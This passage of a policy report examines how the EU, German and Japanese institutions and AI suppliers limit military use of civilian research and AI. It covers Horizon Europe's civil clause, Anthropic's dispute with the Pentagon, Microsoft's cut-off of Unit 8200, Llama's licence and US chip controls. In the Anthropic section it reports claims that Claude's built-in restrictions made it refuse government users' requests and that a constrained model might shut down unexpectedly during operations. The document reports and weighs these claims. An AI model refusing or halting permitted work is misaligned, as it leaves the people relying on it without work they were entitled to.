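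The start-ups were already subject to the civil-only rule. By singling them out, the Commission effectively conceded that a company can follow the rule and still develop something an army wants. However, the proposal was a political response to the war and did not rest on a finding that any company had broken its grant terms.

The proposal needed a qualified majority of member states and did not get one that summer. The Commission could not use the civil clause to act on its concern, and a political decision depended on governments that disagreed about the war.

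### An exception for the EU's own companies

Less than five months later, the EU agreed to relax the rule so that it could support its own defence companies. On 16 December 2025 the European Parliament adopted an amending regulation that its negotiators had already settled with member states. The Left group had tabled an amendment to reject the plan altogether, but it failed. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) contains the adopted text, which makes two exceptions for the EIC:

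- Its ordinary support for start-ups may include projects with potential dual-use applications, as long as they also advance civilian use.
- Its scale-up scheme, which buys shares in growing companies, may back "critical defence technologies". The scheme should encourage dual-use potential only "where appropriate", so a company could qualify with a purely military product.

The rest of Horizon Europe remained civilian. The regulation justifies the exceptions on the grounds that defence start-ups have more trouble raising money than other start-ups, and that no existing EU defence scheme can buy shares in them directly. These are good reasons to create a new source of money, but weaker reasons to take it from a civilian programme, because governments could instead have let the European Defence Fund buy shares. According to the regulation, however, the EU's current programmes, including the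 Defence Fund, lack the necessary "scale, flexibility or speed".

A less conspicuous clause means the EIC's investment fund may now reinvest repayments and revenues from the EIC's pilot phase, including in defence. This money would normally return to the EU budget after a time. The pilot was part of Horizon 2020, the previous research programme, which also had a civil-only rule. A medical start-up that repays support from that programme could therefore help to finance a drone maker.

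Most of the safeguards attached to the exceptions concern nationality. The defence investments are open to companies in the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries such as Norway. A company under foreign control generally needs guarantees approved by its host government. For dual-use projects, the Commission can limit a call for proposals to member states, or to member states and selected associated countries. This lets it exclude Israeli start-ups without formally suspending Israel.

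The Commission must also monitor the exceptions and collect data on them. This could improve the public record, because the EIC's defence investments will be labelled as such, while a civil-only rule does not require anyone to report that a result later reached an army.

Horizon Europe's civil clause was harder to change than the priorities of Britain's Turing Institute, which a minister redirected with a letter. The clause is in legislation, so the European Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree to the change, but they did so within a year.

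### Grants and shares for defence start-ups

The European Innovation Council (EIC) opened to dual-use and defence companies on 17 June 2026. European Innovation Council (2026) describes the new terms. *Dual-use and defence technologies*, a Danish guide for applicants from ufsn.dk, explains how the equity limits differ between schemes.

| Scheme | Companies it can support | Support for each company |
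|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Civilian or dual-use | Grant of up to €2.5 million and equity of up to €10 million |
| Scale Up | Civilian or dual-use | Equity of €10–30 million |
| Defence Scale Up | Developers of critical defence technologies | Equity of €10–30 million |

The defence scheme has €100 million, enough for three to ten companies and only about a thousandth of Horizon Europe's budget. Even so, this will be the first time an EU programme buys shares directly in defence companies. Private investors have to provide most of the money, because each funding round must be at least three to five times the size of the EIC's investment. Applications closed on 28 October and the EIC expects to announce results in early 2027, so the scheme has not yet strengthened any military.

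The EIC defines dual-use more narrowly than most people do. According to ufsn.dk, a company needs a credible commercial case in both civilian and defence markets, and it is not enough that soldiers could use its technology. A start-up that once had reason to play down its military customers now has to show that it could find some if it wants support as a dual-use company.

### The programme after 2027

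The Commission had already proposed going much further in July 2025, in its plan for the next Horizon Europe, which will run from 2028 to 2034. Projects with both civilian and military uses would be eligible across the programme, an approach that became known as "dual use by default". The December regulation called its exceptions "targeted" and limited them to the current budget period, but the Commission's plan would drop the general civilian-only rule from 2028.

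Member states agreed most of their position in June 2026. Under the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), the programme would follow the principle of "dual-use by design". Some calls would be only for dual-use technologies, and researchers could also propose dual-use work in open calls. The EIC would continue to support defence start-ups, while other defence research would stay in a separate programme. The new regulation would repeal the current one, including its civil-only rule.

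| | Original rules for 2021–2027 | After the December 2025 amendment | Member states' position for 2028–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research grants | Civilian aims only | Civilian aims only | Dual-use work allowed |
| EIC support for dual-use start-ups | No exception to the civilian rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| EIC support for purely military products | Forbidden | Allowed in the scale-up scheme | Allowed, up to a budget limit |

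The member states' text also contains a "research security" safeguard. One of the risks it covers is the undesirable transfer of critical knowledge, for instance for "military or intelligence purposes in third countries". The present rule concerns military aims in general, whoever the customer is, whereas the proposed one would guard against use by foreign armies and treat use by Europe's own as a benefit.

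The European University Association, which represents more than 900 universities and other members, argues that allowing dual-use work in every part of the programme could damage its civilian character. It would prefer clearly identified dual-use calls with strong safeguards, and particularly wants to protect basic research (EUA, 2026). It has also strongly opposed defence-only projects in the EIC, though it acknowledges that member states have capped the budget for these. It worries that poorly targeted security measures could obstruct international research.

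The European Commission cites the war in Ukraine and Europe's reliance on foreign technology as reasons for opening the European Innovation Council (EIC) to defence. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, argued at the time that the EIC "was built to take risks" and should take them for European security too. The EIC adds that private investment in defence start-ups is fragmented and that no other EU programme can buy shares in them.

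A study for Parliament's technology panel supports more money for dual-use work. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026), the study examined seven groups of technologies, including AI, and found that Europe is good at the science but weak at turning it into products. Europe has one of the world's highest concentrations of quantum researchers, for example, but holds about 10% of quantum patents, compared with 49% for the United States. Nadine Whelpton, a co-author of the study, thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of risk capital for companies ready to grow.

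If she is right, the evidence favours something close to the universities' position. A shortage of capital for growing companies is a reason to let the EIC buy shares in them, but a weak reason to change the terms of a mathematician's grant. The best counter-argument is that researchers can't always tell in advance which work will have military uses, so a civil-only rule may make cautious applicants avoid useful subjects. But the rule already permits civilian research with unforeseen military uses, so the Commission could deal with much of this problem by explaining the rule better.

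The negotiations are continuing. On 10 November 2026 Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its position by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The committee wants a budget of €200 billion, compared with the Commission's proposed €175 billion, and firm guarantees for the EIC and for the European Research Council, which funds basic research. The vote covered the whole programme, so it is a poor guide to opinion on dual use.

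The full Parliament still had to approve the committee's position. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not list Horizon Europe among the main votes of the late-November session. Talks also cannot start until member states complete their own mandate, because their June position left the budget undecided. Most of Horizon Europe remains limited to civilian research until the end of 2027.

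### Who may use the AI computing centres

The EU funds computing power as well as research. Its EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership with member states, other countries and industry, buys supercomputers and runs "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to AI chips. It is now preparing much larger "AI gigafactories" for training and running the biggest models.

EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation, available on EUR-Lex, has a weaker civil clause than Horizon Europe. Under its preamble, use of the supercomputers "should focus on civilian applications", including cybersecurity work that may be dual-use. A preamble helps courts interpret a regulation but does not usually create duties by itself. The next paragraph of the preamble provides for direct access in cases that the EU considers essential to its security and defence, so military use was possible from the start.

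The gigafactories are even less restricted to civilian use. The December 2025 amendments describe them as future "key infrastructure" for expanding AI in defence technologies. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which sets out how they will work, includes no requirement for civilian-only use in its article on gigafactories.

The EU may contribute up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its contribution. A consortium, which will normally include private companies, pays the rest. The EU and the states get computing time in proportion to what they paid. If the states together matched a 17% EU contribution, about two-thirds of the time would remain with the consortium.

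The EU's share is free to use for public bodies, for companies doing research with EU grants, and for smaller companies developing new products. EuroHPC's governing board will write separate rules for giving time to projects "related to security". Those rules will largely determine how much of the EU's share goes to defence work. A defence company that did not qualify could presumably rent time from the consortium.

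The EU may also give free computing time to teams that build advanced open models, if they make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. An army could then use such a model without applying for access to a gigafactory.

The controls on gigafactories mainly guard against foreign influence. A body of public representatives must approve access for foreign organisations that might threaten the EU's interests, and any major change in a gigafactory's purpose. The operators must report each year on the use of the EU's computing time. These reports could show how much of that time went to security projects, if EuroHPC published them and the categories were detailed enough.

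The new regulation also loosens a separation between budgets. Under the 2021 regulation, Horizon Europe's contribution to EuroHPC could fund only research grants, while another programme, Digital Europe, paid for computers. The 2026 regulation removes those restrictions and raises Horizon Europe's maximum contribution from €900 million to €1.66 billion. Horizon Europe's civil-only rule still applies to research it funds, but it becomes harder to tell which programme paid for a particular hour on a shared machine.

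The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Member states insisted on this because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. The Act still covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes, and military systems that a police force later adopts. Removing the exclusion, like removing the one in South Korea's AI law, would do little to limit the transfer of civilian AI to military use.

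### German civil clauses and Bavaria's ban

Several German universities adopted civil clauses, which commit them to peaceful research, long before Horizon Europe existed. The University of Bremen did so in 1986, during the peace movement of the late Cold War, and about seventy German universities and colleges have since followed. Most of these clauses are resolutions or sentences in a university's charter. They cover all of a university's work, whoever funds it, so they are broader than a condition on one fund.

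University clauses that limit research to civilian work are also difficult to enforce. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, so a university that forbade a professor to accept a lawful defence grant could expect a court challenge. In practice, the clauses work mainly through advice, ethics committees and colleagues' disapproval.

German states are responsible for higher education and have taken opposite positions on civil clauses. Bremen has required its public universities to have them since 2015. North Rhine-Westphalia wrote a similar commitment into its law in 2014 and removed it in 2019. Bavaria banned civil clauses in 2024. Under the same law, universities should cooperate with the German armed forces, and the state government can require them to do so when national security demands it.

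Reportedly, no Bavarian university had a civil clause when the state banned them, so the ban itself changed little. The law's power to require cooperation could matter more. Opponents challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025.

Both sides appeal to academic freedom. Supporters of the ban on civil clauses argue that such a clause lets a majority in the university senate decide what a colleague may study. Opponents reply that a university should be free to choose its own principles. The supporters' argument is reasonable when applied to binding clauses, but it does not justify compulsory cooperation, which could also override a researcher's choice.

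There is little good evidence on whether the German clauses have changed what universities study. A simple comparison of universities with and without clauses would mislead, because universities whose staff already dislike military work are more likely to adopt them.

### Japan's Science Council and the defence grants

The evidence from Japan is better because its defence ministry counts the applications it receives. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared that scientists would never take part in research for war. It renewed the pledge in 1967, after news that the US Army had funded Japanese science, and this time referred to research for military purposes. The council can't bind universities, but many treated its position as the norm.

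In 2015 the defence ministry's procurement agency began offering grants for basic research that might later be useful for defence, and researchers could publish the results. In March 2017 the Science Council reaffirmed its two earlier statements and warned that the scheme involved too much government intervention in research. It advised universities to set up their own reviews of proposals for research that might have military uses.

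The agency's figures for the first four years show how universities responded.

| Year | All applications | From universities | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 109 | 58 | 53% |
| 2016 | 44 | 23 | 52% |
| 2017 | 104 | 22 | 21% |
| 2018 | 73 | 12 | 16% |

Between 2016 and 2017, the government raised the scheme's annual budget from 600 million yen to 11 billion yen. Applications from companies and research institutes almost quadrupled, from 21 to 82, while university applications fell by one. The Science Council's statement probably held universities back, but some of the new money was for large projects that suited companies better, which would have reduced the universities' share anyway. University applications had fallen more in 2016, before the statement, and applications from everyone else fell by about the same proportion that year. The agency had funded only nine projects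 in the first round, which may have discouraged people from applying again.

In 2018, Hokkaido University gave up a defence grant it already had for research on reducing the friction between ships and water, citing the council's position. Friction also matters to ferries and cargo ships, so a civilian funder could have paid for much the same work. Refusing a defence grant prevents the ministry from influencing a project, but the navy may still be able to read the results.

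The restraint did not last, and by 2025 universities were submitting more than a hundred applications a year, although the council had not withdrawn its statements. Tight university budgets and growing regional threats probably both contributed. The council had also softened its tone. In 2022 its president, the physicist Takaaki Kajita, wrote to the government that it had become difficult to divide research simply into dual-use and non-dual-use.

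## Limits that AI suppliers put on military use

Horizon Europe's civil clause covers only the research that a grant pays for, so armies are free to use the published results. Private AI companies try to control how others use their technology by writing forbidden uses into contracts, cutting off customers who break the rules, and attaching licences to models that anyone can download. A state programme that relies on a commercial model must also accept its supplier's limits. Since 2024, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each learned how much control one of these methods gives them.

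### Anthropic's two exceptions

The American company Anthropic makes the language model Claude, which US intelligence and defence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the company and the Pentagon came into conflict, relying mostly on facts that neither side disputes. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick out a target and fire on it without a human decision.

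The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million for the company's help in adopting AI. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards of the same size that summer.

In the autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

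Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because the company's testing suggested that it was not reliable enough, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He objected to surveillance partly because existing laws were not written to address what AI can do with information about Americans, so a promise to stay within the law might rule out very little.

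Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new name for the defence secretary), did not want a supplier to have any veto over the armed forces. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If accurate, this is the Pentagon's best argument, because no commander could plan an operation that depended on phoning a contractor.

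In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that if it did not, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

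Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and told all companies that do business with the military to end their commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here".

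### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government keep risky technology out of its systems. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
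| Work the Pentagon can bar | Supplying sensitive national-security systems | Pentagon contracts, and subcontracts for Pentagon work |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The government had rarely used either law. Lawfare identified only one earlier public case, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. No American company had ever received the label, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted when it temporarily blocked the government's measures in March.

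In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence very thin. It consisted mainly of a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract.

Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government eventually stopped disputing this. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company might slip something harmful into a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it, and the government didn't explain why those tests would miss it.

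Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She struck down the designation under the 2010 law and ruled against the federal ban and the order to contractors. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any AI supplier it liked.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gave three main reasons for thinking that Claude posed a risk. The first was that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and the second was that those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The third was a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a current military operation abroad, which left the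 Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

The majority did not think the law required a hostile motive. It read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI.

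Some of the incidents look less serious in the San Francisco record. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about the operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

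Katsas had a stronger argument about the general danger. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Soldiers can't depend on a model if they can't predict when it will refuse. But that problem comes from how Anthropic trains Claude, and deleting two prohibitions from a contract would not change the training. Other companies' models have the same problem, and in San Francisco the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

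Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 law to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Almost any usage policy could then count as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

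Henderson's interpretation seems more natural for a list of acts that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's best point is that Congress wrote "an adversary" in the 2010 law but "any person" in the 2018 one, which suggests it wanted the newer law to apply more broadly.

Because of this difference in wording, both courts could be right about the law each applied. Before the appeals ruling, the government had similarly told the court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The courts' accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation, while Katsas found an ordinary contract dispute. They also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before hearing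 from the company, while Katsas was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the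 government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

Unless a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other federal agencies may still use Claude, and a defence contractor may use it for work unrelated to its Pentagon contracts.

The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as dangerous. In April 2026, news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Senior White House officials also met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model.

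### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance, or to direct autonomous weapons where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard a few days earlier.

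OpenAI's two limits sound almost the same as Anthropic's, and Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. But OpenAI's limits are tied to Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon could relax them by changing that policy, whereas it would need Anthropic's consent to change Anthropic's terms. However, OpenAI said it would supply its models only through the cloud and run its own safety checks there, so it may learn more about how the armed forces use its models than Anthropic could about how they use Claude Gov.

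Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". The company had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon used Claude for either forbidden purpose, but Anthropic would probably not have known if it had.

The terms determined which company supplied the armed forces, but did much less to limit what the armed forces could do with AI, because other suppliers were immediately available. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about staying. Anthropic is large enough to survive this, but a smaller supplier watching the dispute might well decide to drop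 its restrictions before being asked to.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier that runs a customer's software and data on its own servers can switch them off, which Anthropic could not do. Microsoft cut off services in this way in September 2025 to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit.

Journalists, not Microsoft, discovered the use. Microsoft employees had protested for more than a year about the company's work for the Israeli armed forces, and in May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own machines. That August, The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's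 cloud service. The reporters relied on leaked documents and sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. They estimated that the unit stored about 11,500 terabytes of data, most of it in the Netherlands.

Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it hired a law firm for a second review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the Israeli data, because Microsoft promises customers to keep their content private. The records supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, such as the amount of storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian for its reporting.

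The cut-off was narrow, as Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli armed forces and continued to provide cybersecurity to Israel. The unit also had seven weeks' warning after the first article. According to The Guardian, it moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the decision would not harm the army's operations. Officials would have reason to say that in any case, but moving to another provider does seem unlikely to cause much harm.

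Microsoft had much less leverage over Unit 8200 than the United States once had over Taiwan's nuclear programme, because several companies sell cloud storage. They have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop one from taking a customer that another has turned away. Withdrawing a service is more effective when the customer depends on something only one supplier has, such as a model well ahead of its rivals.

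The episode may still have deterred others. It was the first publicly known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli armed forces since the war in Gaza began. Another army might now keep its most controversial data on its own computers, which would cost it money but leave the supplier able to see even less of that data.

### Llama's licence

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Users must accept a policy that forbids uses including military work, warfare and espionage.

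In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama for military purposes. In a paper that June, six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a system called ChatBIT. They built it by further training an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions that would help with operational decisions. They said it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. In a separate paper, two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to work on ways to jam enemy electronics from the air.

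Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also said that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. That was a fair point about the damage, since ChatBIT's extra training used only about 100,000 military dialogues, which is very little for a language model, and Reuters found no proof that any unit had used the system. The PLA also now has good Chinese models available, including DeepSeek's. But it was odd for Meta to suggest that breaking its own rule was harmless.

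Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security. It extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to several European and Asian allies, NATO and EU institutions. The first announcement named large partners such as Lockheed Martin that were already working with Llama, so Meta had probably planned the change before the report.

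Llama's licence originally banned all military use. Whether it permits such use now depends on which military is using the model, much like the EU's proposed rules for research after 2027.

### Why the licence is hard to enforce

A licence on a downloaded model is hard to enforce. A user needs to contact Meta at most once, to get the files, and can avoid even that by copying them from somebody else. The model then runs on the user's own computers and sends nothing back to Meta. Further training changes the model's answers and can hide its origin, so Meta might not recognise a military version even if it could test one. The ChatBIT researchers were easy to identify only because they named Llama in a published paper.

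Meta has little recourse even when it knows that a user has breached its licence. It can declare that the licence has ended, but the model files keep working. It could sue in the United States, but a judgment there would have little effect on a PLA laboratory, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order the laboratory to delete a useful tool. The legal basis for a claim is uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's parameters. Meta would also find it hard to prove financial loss from a product it gives away.

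A licence restrains organisations that worry about lawsuits and their reputation. Lockheed Martin, for example, has lawyers, American assets and a reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. Before November 2024, Meta's ban on military use of Llama therefore probably restricted American defence companies more than it did China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The ban worked on the armies that were easiest to hold to the licence, which was a partial success if the aim was to keep the model from all armies, but it was close to useless for stopping the model from helping a rival.

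South Korea would struggle to restrict A.X K2 because foreign armies can already download it. Legal controls on chips, however, can block some shipments.

### Who should decide?

The three methods compare as follows.

| | Contract terms (Anthropic) | Withdrawal of service (Microsoft) | Licence on an open-weight model (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the supplier detects a breach | Mainly by asking the customer or its contractors | Through its own business records, after journalists reported the use | From papers that the users publish |
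| What it can do about one | Sue, or refuse further business | Disable the service | Protest, or sue where a court has power over the user |
| How the customer got round it | The Pentagon bought from rivals | Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data | The researchers ignored it |
| Who set the limit | Anthropic, with the Pentagon's agreement until late 2025 | Microsoft, in its standard terms | Meta, which later chose the exempt governments |

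Withdrawal is the only method that physically stops a customer's use, but all three suppliers were bad at finding out what their customers were doing. Suppliers could detect more if they kept military models on their own servers and monitored how customers used them. Armed forces have good reason to refuse this, because the company's staff, or anyone who hacked the company, could see their secret plans. Suppliers are therefore likely to know least about the most sensitive uses.

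Some people think companies should not impose these limits at all. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary of war have to balance the risks of military AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to support the government in the appeals court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters cannot remove Amodei or Smith as they can a president. A company might also impose limits for worse reasons, such as a commercial quarrel or pressure from a foreign government. Other countries have more cause to worry than the United States, since most of them would depend on a foreign company's judgement.

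This objection is strong against a supplier that interferes with operations after making a deal, but weaker against one that states its terms in advance and lets the customer go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A supplier that declines to sell a product for a particular use leaves the government free to buy it from someone else, build it or pass a law. If every leading company refused the same use, their refusal would start to look like policy, but in 2026 the Pentagon had a replacement the same day.

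Anthropic's two prohibitions should be judged separately. One raises the technical question of whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, and Anthropic knows a great deal about how the model fails. A manufacturer that says its product isn't fit for some purpose is giving useful information, and an army would be unwise to punish it for that. The other raises the political question of how much the state should be able to learn about its citizens, on which Anthropic's engineers have no special authority. Congress could settle that question by limiting AI surveillance by law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

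A government that pays for a civilian model could also set limits on its military use in the grant agreement. Those limits would come from officials who answer to a parliament, so the objection about unelected companies would not apply. They would be no easier to monitor than Anthropic's, but the funder could withhold the next round of money or computing power from a developer that ignored them. South Korea's science ministry has this power over the developers in its contest, and has used it to help the defence ministry get a model.

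## Export controls and the screening of researchers

Meta could do almost nothing about Chinese military researchers who had already downloaded its model. Governments have more power over goods and people that cross a border, because they can prosecute a company that ships chips without a licence and refuse a student a visa. The United States and Britain use these powers to keep civilian technology and training from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), among others. China's government wants its armed forces to have both, so this section calls a transfer "unwanted" when the American or British government opposes it.

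### Licences for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether companies may export goods, software and technical knowledge on a control list. It classifies AI chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

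The rules have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for the most powerful AI chips going to China and normally refuses them |
| October 2023 | BIS adds weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China, such as the A800 |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but says in May that it will not enforce it |
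| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider H200 exports to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips abroad and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exporting H200-class chips to China. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military user or purpose, and that no military or blacklisted organisation will use them remotely. The buyer must screen its own customers. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of its American sales, measured by processing power, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

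The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter says, but no similar outside body checks what the chip is used for in China. Although BIS says it will routinely verify parts of the paperwork, the ban on military use relies mainly on assurances from the exporter and the buyer. One surprisingly broad condition bars cloud companies and their customers from passing on the parameters of a model trained on these chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from releasing such a model with open weights, and the PLA gets many of its models from open-weight releases. It is hard to see how BIS could enforce the condition.

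Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

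The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears buyers will pass them on, but it exempts American-owned users. Morrison Foerster's list of changes doesn't include withdrawing the H200 policy, so the policy appears to remain in force. More changes may follow, because Congress is considering further bills. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and says a middle path is more likely than either.

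### Two lists of organisations

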